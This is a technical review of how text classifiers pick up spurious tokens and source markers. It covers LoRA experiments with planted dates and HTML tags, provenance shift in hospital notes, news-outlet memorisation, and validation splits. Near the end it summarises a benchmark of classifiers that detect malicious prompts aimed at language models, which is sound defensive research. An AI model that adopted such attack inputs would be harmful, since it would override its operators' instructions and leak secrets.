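Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware: A Few Spurious Tokens Can Manipulate Your Finetuned Model*, inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into a large number of training texts for language-model classifiers. The "few" in the title refers to the number of insertions in each text.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a large model with less compute than full fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. The rank is the number of columns in B, and a higher rank gives the correction more parameters. The main experiments used ranks of 1, 16, 32 and 64 on Snowflake Arctic, OpenELM and Llama 3 models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The tasks used film reviews (IMDB), financial news, multiple-choice questions (CommonSenseQA) and short biographies labelled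 by occupation.

The researchers altered 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the texts in one class. IMDB has 12,500 training reviews in each class, so the lowest level changed 3,125 reviews, an eighth of the training set. In each altered text, they inserted either one item or enough items to equal 5% or 10% of its tokens, at the beginning, at the end or at random positions.

At the largest dose, every training text of one class contained one date and no text of the other class did. The researchers added a date to each of the 25,000 test reviews. A model trained without planted dates put 14,003 of them in class 0. The model that had seen dates only in class 0 put 24,686 there, and the one that had seen them only in class 1 put 24,488 in class 1. Each therefore put about 98% of the reviews in the class that had contained dates in training. However, the date had predicted the label perfectly in training,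 so the models could fit the labels without learning anything else. The dates also varied from text to text, so the models had learned to react to dates in general. A classifier might likewise react to a family of template codes after seeing each one only once or twice.

For the smaller doses, the paper reports accuracy on a test set with insertions minus accuracy on a clean one. It calls this difference "accuracy degradation", but the difference is a gain because the test insertions go with the same class as in training. The table gives the gain in percentage points for the 335-million-parameter Arctic model on IMDB, with half of one class altered.

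| Inserted text | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Dates, 10% of tokens | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
| Country names, 10% of tokens | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% of tokens | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |

The position of the insertion changed these figures by only about 0.2 points. Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a higher rank makes a model more vulnerable to a single token and less vulnerable to many. The single-token claim is doubtful, since it fails for dates in this table. An earlier draft by Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) reported a rise from about 4 points to 11 for a single token, but the later version's corresponding figures fall slightly.

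A small gain in accuracy may mean that the model doesn't use the token, or only that it had few errors left to correct. If half of one class carries the token in the test set, the token can raise the average accuracy of the two classes by at most 25 points, and only by correcting reviews that the model would otherwise get wrong. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained less than one point. But if it already classified 96% of that class correctly, correcting every error in the reviews with the token would add only one point.

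Large gains are easier to interpret. The smallest Arctic model gained 20.14 points at rank 1 with the heavier dose of dates. To gain that much, it must have misclassified at least 80% of the marked reviews when they had no dates. It had probably learned to treat a missing date as evidence for the other class, which is the second kind of failure in the clinic example. Training for 30,000 steps instead of 500 cut the gain to 5.27 points.

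The problem also occurs without LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning of five models on IMDB produced gains of 1.46 to 14.79 points. Even a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters gained 12.3 points with the heavier dose in half of one class.

### Number, share and exclusivity

The doses in these experiments differ by a factor of thousands.

| Pattern | Examples containing it | Share of training data | Share with one label |
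|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, strongest noise | 1–3 | up to 0.006% | 100% |
| Invented code "NX7" | 6 | 0.075% | 100% |
| *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, smallest dose | about 25 | 0.1% | 100%, then lowered |
| *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, main dose | about 75 | 0.3% | 100% |
| Mateos Salles and colleagues, IMDB | 3,125–12,500 | 12.5–50% | 100% |
| Invented example, "review" | 3,200 | 40% | 52% |

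None of these experiments separates the effect of the number of marked documents from that of their share, because none keeps the number fixed while the collection grows. In a linear classifier, which of the two matters depends on how the developers set the penalty. Suppose the hospital collects 80,000 training letters instead of 8,000 and "NX7" still appears in six. If the loss is a sum over letters and λ stays at 1, the code's weight stays at about 0.9. If the loss is an average and the developers keep the setting that was equivalent to λ = 1 for 8,000 letters, the penalty becomes ten times as strong relative to the six letters, and the weight falls to about 0.16. Share also matters when the number of training steps is fixed, because a rarer token then comes up less often during training.

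The effect of a token's exclusivity to one label is easier to isolate. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* kept names in 0.1% of the reviews and varied the proportion of those reviews that had the matching label. At 80%, or about 20 reviews against 5, the misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, also found that BERT relied less on planted patterns, which included writing style and concepts as well as particular words, as they became more balanced across the labels.

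A few counterexamples can greatly limit the weight a token gains. If one of the six "NX7" letters were negative, and the other words in all six still gave a probability of 70%, the code's weight would stop at about 0.76 even without a penalty. Counterexamples also matter in pre-trained models such as BERT. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that these models resisted spurious correlations better than models trained from scratch because they generalised from a small number of counterexamples. This advantage disappeared when counterexamples were scarce. A token that occurs in six documents can have very few counterexamples, and "NX7" has none.

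### What planted tokens cannot show

Researchers who plant a token know that it means nothing and where it occurs, but they usually plant it in documents chosen at random within a class. A real template code comes with a particular clinic's patients, doctors and phrasing. If the clinic specialises in the disease, its letters probably describe the symptoms clearly, so the classifier makes only small errors on them and the code gains less weight than a planted one would. The code gains more weight if the letters are short and vague. Other text from the same template can share the weight, so a test that removes only the code would understate the classifier's reliance on the template.

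A natural collection also contains many rare tokens, some of which match a label by chance. If half the documents are positive and a token has no connection with the label, there is a 1 in 32 chance that six documents containing it all carry the same label. For a token in two documents, the chance is one half. Training can therefore reduce the same few errors by giving weight to any of several names, dates or unusual words. A planted token is often far more prominent than these other tokens.

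The tests also exaggerate the practical damage. Yang and colleagues added the pattern to every test image outside the target class, and the test for actors' names put a misleading name in every review. These tests measure the effect on documents that contain the token, but the number of errors in use also depends on how common those documents are. If "NX7" appears in one letter in 1,000 at the second hospital, it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if it decides the prediction every time.

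Natural patterns do not always affect models the way planted ones do. Ravuru and Srivastava searched existing datasets for patterns correlated with a label, then edited them out and checked whether the models' predictions changed. On MNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested and RoBERTa on six. On film-review sentiment, they found no pattern that the models exploited. However, their search started from samples of 5,000 texts, in which a token as rare as "NX7" would appear about four times, so it would probably have missed such tokens.

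Chew and colleagues filtered their Amazon reviews rather than inserting words artificially, so "book" and "movie" stayed in sentences that people had written. But these were common words in a large collection. The same filtering with words that occur in only five or ten documents would be much closer to the case of the clinic's code, and none of these text studies tried it.

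## How does the source of a document become a predictor?

Section headers, habits of phrasing and codes such as "NX7" can together identify a clinic, even if each is too rare or too weak to matter alone. If the clinic's letters are positive more often than other letters, a classifier can reduce its training loss by recognising where a letter comes from.

Ding and colleagues describe this as confounding by provenance. It occurs only when the source is linked to both the wording and the label rate. If two hospitals write differently but have the same share of positive notes, recognising the hospital doesn't help the classifier predict the label. The classifier can't recognise the hospital if their notes read alike, even when their shares of positive notes differ.

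### The arithmetic of a source marker

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, put the two links into one formula. It applies to text that marks a source but has no other connection with the label:

P(label | text) = Σ P(label | source) × P(source | text)

The sum is over all sources. The first factor is the label's rate in a source, and the second is the probability that the text comes from that source.

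The Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC) contains 4,405 passages about patients' social history, which four medical students annotated for drug use, employment and similar matters. Of the 2,528 passages from the University of Washington, 1,040 (41.1%) document drug abuse, compared with 371 (19.8%) of the 1,877 from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from another hospital.

Suppose a phrase that has nothing to do with drugs identifies a Washington note with 95% certainty. The phrase alone then implies a probability of drug abuse of

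0.95 × 41.1% + 0.05 × 19.8% = 40.0%

A phrase that identifies a MIMIC note with the same certainty implies a rate of 0.95 × 19.8% + 0.05 × 41.1% = 20.9%. The whole collection averages 32.0%. Relative to that average, the two phrases would justify weights of about +0.35 and −0.58 in a linear classifier, compared with 0.08 for "review" in the clinic example.

With two sources, the formula simplifies to r₂ + q(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the label rates and q is the probability that the document came from the first source. The gap between the rates therefore limits how much a source marker can change the prediction. In SHAC, even a perfect marker of a Washington note implies only a 41.1% probability of a positive label, so it can change the prediction for a borderline note but can't produce a positive prediction without other evidence.

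The formula assumes that the text is unrelated to the label within each source, which is hard to guarantee for real phrases. For example, the Washington notes come from patients with chronic pain, so a phrase about pain treatment could indicate which hospital a note came from and also be real evidence about drug use.

### When the rates change

Suppose the two hospitals' rates swap. The first phrase still identifies a Washington note with 95% certainty, but it now implies a 20.9% probability of drug abuse, while the trained classifier still treats it as implying 40.0%. Tan and colleagues call this a provenance shift and define it as

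P(label | source) in training ≠ P(label | source) in use

with the source still influencing both the wording and the label. A provenance shift doesn't require a new hospital, and the overall share of positive notes can stay the same. One of their examples is a hospital that supplied notes selected for a high rate of substance abuse during training and then switches to ordinary clinical notes.

SHAC is close to that example. Its creators chose 71% of the original training notes with a procedure for finding risk factors such as drug use and homelessness. Ding and colleagues therefore think the gap between 41.1% and 19.8% probably reflects how the two sets of notes were sampled, not how common drug abuse is among the patients. A classifier that learned this gap could have the wrong rates from its first day in a clinic.

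### Controlled shifts in the SHAC notes

Ding and colleagues tested how much such a shift matters by drawing training and test sets from SHAC with chosen label rates. Each training set had 2,000 notes, with a positive rate of 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC, so the ratio of the MIMIC rate to the Washington rate was 0.4. Each test set had 500 notes, and the researchers varied this ratio from 0 to 10 across the test sets.

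Within each setting, they kept the overall positive rate and each hospital's share of the notes the same in training and testing. With equal numbers of notes from the two hospitals, for example, a test ratio of 4 means positive rates of 14% for Washington and 56% for MIMIC. They also varied the shares across settings, which gave 1,287 feasible settings, and ran each one five times with different samples.

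In every setting they compared ordinary logistic regression with a version that used backdoor adjustment, a technique from causal inference that Landeiro and Culotta had adapted to text. It has three steps:

1. In training, add features to each note that indicate its hospital.
2. For a new note, calculate the probability of drug abuse once as if the note came from Washington and once as if it came from MIMIC, with the same text both times.
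3. Average the two probabilities, weighting each by that hospital's share of the training notes.

As a formula, this is

P(label | text) = Σ P(label | text, source) × P(source)

The last factor is P(source) instead of the earlier formula's P(source | text), so wording that identifies the hospital no longer changes how much each hospital's rate counts. The method also works on new notes whose source is unknown.

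The added features help only if training assigns the difference in rates to them instead of to each hospital's typical words. Ding and colleagues encouraged this by giving the features a value of 10 instead of 1, so that they need smaller weights for the same effect and an L2 penalty restrains them less.

They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged notes that are positive, and recall is the share of positive notes that the model flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging changes, and a perfect model scores 1.

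With single words as features, the ordinary model scored between 0.87 and 0.95 across the test ratios, while the adjusted model stayed between 0.90 and 0.94. When a far larger share of the positive notes came from MIMIC in testing than in training, the adjusted model led by 0.02 to 0.04. With vectors from Sentence-BERT, a language model that represents a whole passage as a list of numbers, it led by 0.04 to 0.06 at that extreme.

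When the shift went the other way, with an even larger share of the positive notes coming from Washington than in training, the adjusted model scored 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the ordinary model with both kinds of features. This follows from the formula for source markers, because the gap between the hospitals has the same sign as in training but is wider. Washington phrasing therefore predicts drug abuse better than before, and a model that doesn't use it loses useful information.

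These differences are modest, partly because the notes usually mention drug use explicitly, which makes the source less useful to the classifier than it would be in a harder task.

The group then tested larger language models in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023). They measured sensitivity as the slope of AUPRC against the logarithm of the test ratio, so a slope of zero means that the shift has no effect. In one setting without adjustment, the slope's magnitude was 0.028 for Sentence-BERT, 0.016 for single words and 0.013 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Despite its size, Llama 2 was barely more robust than single words. In another setting, adjustment reduced the slope for Sentence-BERT from 0.035 to 0.005 but made a smaller difference for Llama 2.

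### Nineteen algorithms in one benchmark

Both studies trained only a logistic regression on fixed features, whereas Tan and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT. Their toolkit creates provenance shifts of a chosen size and includes 19 training algorithms.

It has three tasks in which the confounder is a real source:

- SHAC, with the hospital as the source.
- MIMIC-Location, which predicts death in hospital from notes, with the route of admission (emergency room, or referral and normal delivery) as the source.
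- HateSpeech, which combines synthetic examples with posts from a white supremacist forum.

Three more tasks use an attribute in place of a source: the patient's sex in another set of MIMIC notes, mentions of Black people in CivilComments, and whether a sentence pair in MNLI comes from fiction.

Half the training documents were positive and half came from each of two sources, but the positive rate was about 80% in one source and 20% in the other. The main test reversed these rates. Tan and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and source the classifier handled worst. For each algorithm and task, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the one that did best on validation data with the same rates as the training data, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

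With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was high from early on when the test data had the same slant as the training data. When the slant was reversed, this score rose slowly or fell as training continued. Stopping training at the best point didn't solve the problem, even when the researchers used the reversed test data to choose that point. The score on the slanted data also didn't predict which of the five runs would do best on the reversed data. The size of the shift was a much better predictor of worst-group accuracy. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of the shift explained 86% to 97% of the variation on the three source tasks.

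Two of the simplest algorithms, upsampling and downsampling, did best on the source tasks. Upsampling repeats documents from the underrepresented groups, and downsampling discards documents from the overrepresented ones, until every source has the same label rate. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the reversed test data.

| Training method | SHAC | MIMIC-Location | HateSpeech | Average, source tasks | Average, attribute tasks |
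|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| DFR | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

LISA and DFR also involve some balancing. LISA trains on blends of two documents that share a label or a source but not both, and DFR retrains the final layer on a balanced subset. None of the other 13 algorithms in the comparison averaged above 0.59 on the source tasks or 0.42 on the attribute tasks. Many of them are designed to make a network's internal representation the same for every source, but they don't correct the differences in label rates between sources.

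Tan and colleagues left the nineteenth algorithm, backdoor adjustment, out of the main comparison because its designers did not intend it for fine-tuned networks. With default settings it scored 0.52 on SHAC, far below ordinary training, but it beat ordinary training on two of the five tasks with reported scores. Its good results with logistic regression don't carry over to BERT without further work.

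### Why equal label rates help

The formula for source markers explains why balancing is effective. If both sources have the same label rate r, the sum equals r regardless of which source the text suggests. A classifier can still recognise which hospital a document came from, but doing so no longer lowers the loss.

In the full SHAC collection, a developer could match the positive rates of the two sources by discarding 673 of the 1,040 positive Washington notes. That would leave 367 positives among 1,855 Washington notes, or 19.8%, the same rate as in MIMIC. It would also remove 15% of the collection, all from the scarcer positive class. Upsampling avoids this loss, but a network might memorise the repeated notes, which could be why upsampling did slightly worse in the benchmark.

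Tan and colleagues also report AUPRC both for all documents pooled together and as an average of the AUPRCs within each source. On the source tasks, downsampling raised the pooled AUPRC from 0.69 to 0.76, while the within-source average hardly moved, from 0.74 to 0.73. On the attribute tasks, the pooled AUPRC rose from 0.51 to 0.71 and the within-source average stayed at 0.69. Balancing seems mainly to correct how the model ranks documents from different sources against each other, and to do little for its ability to tell positive from negative documents within a source.

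Balancing is far from a complete solution. Even the best methods got fewer than half the documents right in the worst group of MIMIC-Location. Balancing also requires a record of each training document's source, and it discards much of the data when there are many small sources, because the rarest combination of source and label limits how much can be kept. The benchmark covered only two sources at a time and one direction of shift. Its main test reversed the label rates of the two sources, and most real changes in those rates are probably smaller.

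### News classifiers that learn the outlet

The hospital experiments used artificial label rates, but in some news collections the source fully determines the label. The NELA-GT collections label whole outlets as reliable or unreliable, using the ratings of fact-checking organisations, and each article inherits its outlet's label. The label rate in every source is therefore 0% or 100%. If a phrase identifies an unreliable outlet with 95% certainty, the article has at least a 95% chance of being labelled unreliable.

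Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on two splits of the 2018 collection. One split divided the articles at random, so the same outlets appeared in training and evaluation, while the other kept the outlets separate. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, repeated the comparison on the 2019 collection, which has 260 outlets. The table gives accuracy in percent, and half the articles in each split are unreliable.

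| Study and model | Same outlets | New outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, logistic regression on titles | 77.5 | 67.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues, RoBERTa on titles | 85.2 | 70.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues, RoBERTa on titles and articles | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Bašić and colleagues, logistic regression | 83.8 | 74.5 |
| Bašić and colleagues, DistilBERT | 91.3 | 75.4 |

In the second study, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, lost almost all its advantage over logistic regression when tested on outlets that were not in the training data. It had apparently used most of its extra capacity to recognise outlets. The logistic regression used outlet names directly, giving "tass" (a Russian news agency) the third-largest weight, "ap" the seventh and "natural news" the ninth.

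Scores could fall on new outlets for reasons other than memorised sources, such as different topics, so Zhou and colleagues ran a more direct test. They shuffled the labels among the outlets, which made "reliable" and "unreliable" arbitrary, and trained again with a random split of articles. A model could now do well only by recognising the outlet and memorising its label. RoBERTa still reached 95.0%, less than two points below its score with the real labels.

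This proves that the model could have reached nearly all of its original score by recognising outlets, but not that it did, since real signs of unreliability might also have helped. The 80.4% on new outlets is consistent with the model using some of these signs, although the five runs ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which outlets the researchers held out.

Part of that variation may come from how closely the new outlets resemble training outlets. The ten new outlets with the highest accuracy were much closer to training outlets with the same label than the ten with the lowest accuracy were. However, Zhou and colleagues measured closeness with RoBERTa's own internal vectors, and outlets that the model classifies correctly will tend to lie near others with the same label, so this evidence is weaker than it appears. They also tested articles from each month of 2019 and found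 no clear decline in accuracy as the gap from the 2018 training articles grew.

### Specialties and hospitals

Sources can also differ within one institution. *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (Khambete, Su and colleagues, 2020) used 2,955 sentences from MIMIC-III that named a cancer, a heart disease or a lung disease. The classifier predicted whether the patient had the disease, didn't have it or might have it.

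The score was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Models trained on one specialty averaged 0.92 on new sentences from that specialty, 0.87 on test sets that mixed it with others, and 0.83 on other specialties alone.

Source markers could cause such a drop, but so could ordinary differences in content. Performance on the "yes" and "no" classes fell as the test sentences became less similar in meaning to the training sentences. A model that has learned how doctors rule out a tumour may misclassify sentences that rule out an irregular heartbeat. Without the label rates in each specialty, or a test like the one with shuffled outlets, the result is evidence of poor transfer but not specifically of confounding.

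Training on several specialties gave a higher average on every test set, with the total number of sentences roughly constant. However, some of the gain must come from overlap between the training and test specialties, since a model trained on all three was never tested on an unfamiliar specialty, as models trained on only one often were.

Parviz, Agius and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Danish Medical Notes*, looked for signs of severe infection in the notes of blood cancer patients at three hospitals. They trained on two hospitals and tested on the third to stop the model from benefiting from individual doctors' writing styles. Notes about infections were also longer, so a model could have used length instead of content. To prevent this, they chose longer notes without infections for training and tested on both a length-matched sample and a random one.

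On the random samples, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was between 84.1% and 84.8% at all three hospitals. On the length-matched samples, it ranged from 78.3% to 83.4%. False alarm rates varied more. In the length-matched samples, the model flagged 26.6% of the men's notes without an infection at one hospital and 40.8% at another.

Parviz and colleagues suggest that data quality or differences in how staff record infections may be responsible. The study doesn't include a model tested on its own training hospitals, so it can't separate the effect of moving to a new hospital from the effect of one hospital's notes being harder to classify. It does show that error rates can differ even when overall accuracy is similar.

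### When using the source is reasonable

A source's label rate helps a classifier make predictions as long as the rate stays the same. If most of a clinic's patients have a disease, a letter from that clinic is more likely to concern someone who has it, and a classifier that ignores this will make more errors across the hospital's letters. The ordinary model showed this benefit in SHAC, where it slightly outperformed backdoor adjustment when the Washington notes kept their higher rate.

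The clearest measurements come from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, with images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where only 1.2% were. Ranking the images by hospital alone predicted the pneumonia label with an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of these images.

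To isolate the effect of the label rates, they then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They tested each network on new images from the same two hospitals, with the same label rates as in training, and on images from a third source in Indiana.

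| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A larger gap between the hospitals improved the results at those hospitals and appeared to worsen them in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

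Much of the benefit at the original hospitals appears only when their images are pooled. The network trained on all the available images had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Recognising the hospital can't help a doctor at Mount Sinai decide which patients have pneumonia, because all of them are at Mount Sinai. Pooling was not harmful in itself. The same network had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for networks trained on one hospital's images, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

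Whether the source is worth using therefore depends on what causes its label rate. A clinic that specialises in a disease may keep a high rate for years. In SHAC, the rates depend largely on how researchers picked the notes. At Mount Sinai, most images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and this would still affect the pneumonia rate when the classifier is in use. But the rate also reflects how the images were labelled, because pneumonia was counted as present even when a radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility.

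A developer who wants to use a stable rate can enter the source as a separate field instead of leaving the classifier to infer it from templates and phrasing. If the rate changes, the developer can correct for it by multiplying the predicted odds by the new odds of the label in that source divided by the old odds. If the Washington rate falls from 41.1% to 19.8%, for example, this factor is 0.35, and a predicted probability of 60% drops to 35%. The correction assumes that the wording of positive notes and of negative notes from that hospital has not changed. It also depends on an accurate estimate of the new rate, which requires some recent labelled notes.

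## Why do validation scores stay high?

A validation score falls only when the classifier gets validation documents wrong. A shared artefact causes no such errors because its link with the label also holds in the validation set. A training-only artefact barely affects the score because few or no validation documents contain the token. Developers can reduce the first problem by splitting the data by source instead of at random, but this makes the second problem worse for a token such as "NX7".

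### Artefacts that also work in validation

A random split puts the same patterns in the training and test sets. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, studied a version of BERT for biomedical text that reads abstracts and decides whether one protein attaches a phosphate group to another. They fitted a simple model to each abstract's common words and surface features, such as how close together the protein names were. Its predictions matched the true labels about equally well in both sets, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.54 in training and 0.55 in the test set. They matched the BERT classifier's own test predictions even better, with a kappa of 0.73, so the classifier had probably learned similar patterns.

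On the test set, 62.5% of the classifier's positive predictions were correct. When experts checked 30 of its confident positive predictions on new abstracts, only six (20%) were correct. Thirty is a small sample, and true cases are probably rarer among randomly chosen abstracts than in the test set, which would lower precision even for a classifier without artefacts.

Choosing a model by its validation score can favour one that fails on new topics. In one experiment on the fake-news collection, Verma trained and tested on different topics but took the validation set from the training topics, as a developer without labelled documents from the new topics would have to. A linear classifier reached a validation F1 of 0.993 and DistilBERT reached 0.9995, so a developer would have picked DistilBERT. On the new topics, DistilBERT labelled almost every article fake and its F1 was 0.26.

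Much of that fall has a simpler cause, which is that only 12% of the test articles were fake, compared with 46% under the random split. A lower share of fake articles reduces F1 for any classifier that raises many false alarms. After Verma restored the 46% share, DistilBERT scored 0.69 and the linear classifier 0.94. Labelling every article fake would have scored 0.63. DistilBERT still ranked fake articles above real ones fairly well (its AUC was 0.965), so a better threshold would have recovered much of the loss, but nothing in the validation set indicated that the threshold was wrong.

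Repeated text has a similar effect. Under a simple random split of Verma's collection, 19% of the test articles were word-for-word copies of training articles. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) studied the task of assigning product codes to short purchase descriptions, using 1.26 million records from two US states. In each state, about 61% of the test descriptions also appeared in training. On the Californian records, a simple classifier was right for 56.0% of the repeated descriptions and 31.9% of the new ones.

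Some of that gap may exist because frequently bought items are easier to classify. Gupta, whose employer sells a product of this kind, also reports that reviewers at three organisations accepted 32.4% of its suggestions for new descriptions. This is close to the lower figure, but the organisations used their own product categories, so the match could be partly luck.

### Tokens that validation hardly tests

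If developers hold out a random 20% of the collection for validation, each document has an 80% chance of staying out of the validation set. A token that occurs in m documents therefore has about a 0.8^m chance of being absent from that set. With a 10% validation set, the chance is about 0.9^m.

| Documents with the token | Average number in a 20% validation set | Chance of none, 20% set | Chance of none, 10% set |
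|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 51% | 73% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 26% | 53% |
| 12 | 2.4 | 7% | 28% |
| 30 | 6 | 0.1% | 4% |

A collection contains many rare tokens. If 1,000 of them occur in six documents each, about 260 will be missing from a 20% validation set.

Even if one letter with "NX7" is among the 2,000 validation letters, it can change the accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the standard error of an accuracy measured on 2,000 letters is about 0.67 points, 13 times as large.

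Even a perfectly precise score would not reveal the problem. All six letters with the code are positive, so a large weight on "NX7" pushes each of them towards the right label. The weight causes errors only on negative letters with the code, and the collection has none. Five-fold cross-validation also fails to reveal the problem, for the same reason. It divides the letters into five parts and validates on each in turn, after training on the other four. When one of the six letters is held out, on average four of the other five are in the training set, and they push the code's weight towards the right label.

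This also affects how developers tune the model. In the earlier calculation, a smaller penalty λ gave "NX7" a much larger weight. If no validation letter contains the code, its weight doesn't affect the validation score, so the developers will choose λ for its effect on other words. If a validation letter does contain the code, a smaller λ can only make the model look better on that letter.

### Splitting by source

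In leave-one-source-out evaluation, developers train on all sources but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each source. If a classifier relied on one clinic's template instead of the symptoms, its score drops on another clinic's letters, where the template doesn't help.

But a token that occurs in only one source can never be on both sides of such a split. If the clinic that prints "NX7" is in the training set, no test letter contains the code, and if that clinic is held out for testing, the code has no weight because it was not in training. A random split, by contrast, has a 74% chance of putting at least one of the six letters in the validation set.

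| Pattern | Random split | Split by source |
|---|---|---|
| A template on most of one clinic's letters | On both sides, raises the score | On one side only, so the score drops if the classifier relied on it |
| "NX7", in six letters from one clinic | In training only, or in both sets with the same label | Always on one side only, so its weight is never tested |
| A code that two clinics use for different patients | On both sides, in similar proportions | On both sides with different label rates, so errors appear |
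| A habit that all the clinics share | On both sides, raises the score | On both sides, raises the score |

The third row describes the only case in which a split by source can reveal that a code causes the classifier to make errors. The hospital's developers would need labelled letters from the second hospital, where "NX7" marks the vaccination clinic.

The split also has to keep the text that determines the label from appearing in both the training and evaluation sets. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a text corpus whose developers held out whole groups of examples, which they called families. No family was in both sets, and no evaluation text appeared word for word in training. Yet each of the 114,321 evaluation examples used a phrase that was also in the training set, and that phrase determined the label.

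Splitting by date has the same weakness when sources keep their habits. Verma's linear classifier scored 0.991 on later articles, with the share of fake articles matched, and 0.9905 under the random split. This agrees with the month-by-month test by Zhou and colleagues. In Gupta's purchase records, 27% to 52% of the test descriptions still appeared in the training data after splitting by date or supplier.

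Scores from a split by source are also less precise. RoBERTa's accuracy on new outlets, for example, varied by more than 30 points depending on the outlets chosen. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) explains that leaving a source out should also underestimate performance on a new source somewhat, while ordinary cross-validation should overestimate it. One likely reason for the underestimate is that each test model trains on fewer sources than the final model.

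A random split is still the right choice for some purposes. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that the split should depend on what the evaluation is for. If the hospital will only use its classifier on letters from the same clinics, and the clinics' templates and label rates stay the same, the random split gives the better estimate.

### Leaving out one of 18 datasets

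*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of split. The task was to detect malicious prompts, which are inputs meant to make a language model break its rules, reveal secrets or follow an attacker's instructions. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. A logistic regression classified each prompt from a language model's internal activations at the end of the user's message.

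Two of the datasets were so similar that Fomin merged them for the evaluation, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier can label a prompt from any of those 11 correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. The table compares the AUC from five-fold cross-validation with the AUC from leaving each dataset out of training in turn.

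| Language model | Cross-validation | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9. Llama had an AUC of 0.997 on a conventional test set from the same sources, so that test revealed the gap no better than cross-validation did. For individual datasets, the difference in accuracy ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points. Datasets with only one label don't explain the whole gap, because the difference averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both labels.

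Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The malicious-prompt classifier therefore had easy access to information about the source, but this result alone does not prove that it used that information. Datasets also differ in subject matter, which is a legitimate way to tell them apart.

The gap has possible causes besides artefacts. Leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of a type of attack, and a classifier may fail on a new type without relying on anything spurious. Part of the gap may also come from how Fomin combined the results. Each leave-one-out run produces a different classifier, and the pooled AUC compares their scores as if they were on one scale. The best threshold varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so the scales probably differed.

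*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a later study that used many of the same datasets, supports the view that artefacts are not the whole explanation. It ended each prompt with a short request to classify the text. With a Llama model, this raised the AUC on two left-out datasets from about 80% to about 90%. A Qwen model, which started at about 90% on both, changed less. The training datasets were no less distinctive than before, so some of the original drop in performance must have come from activations that contained too little useful information.

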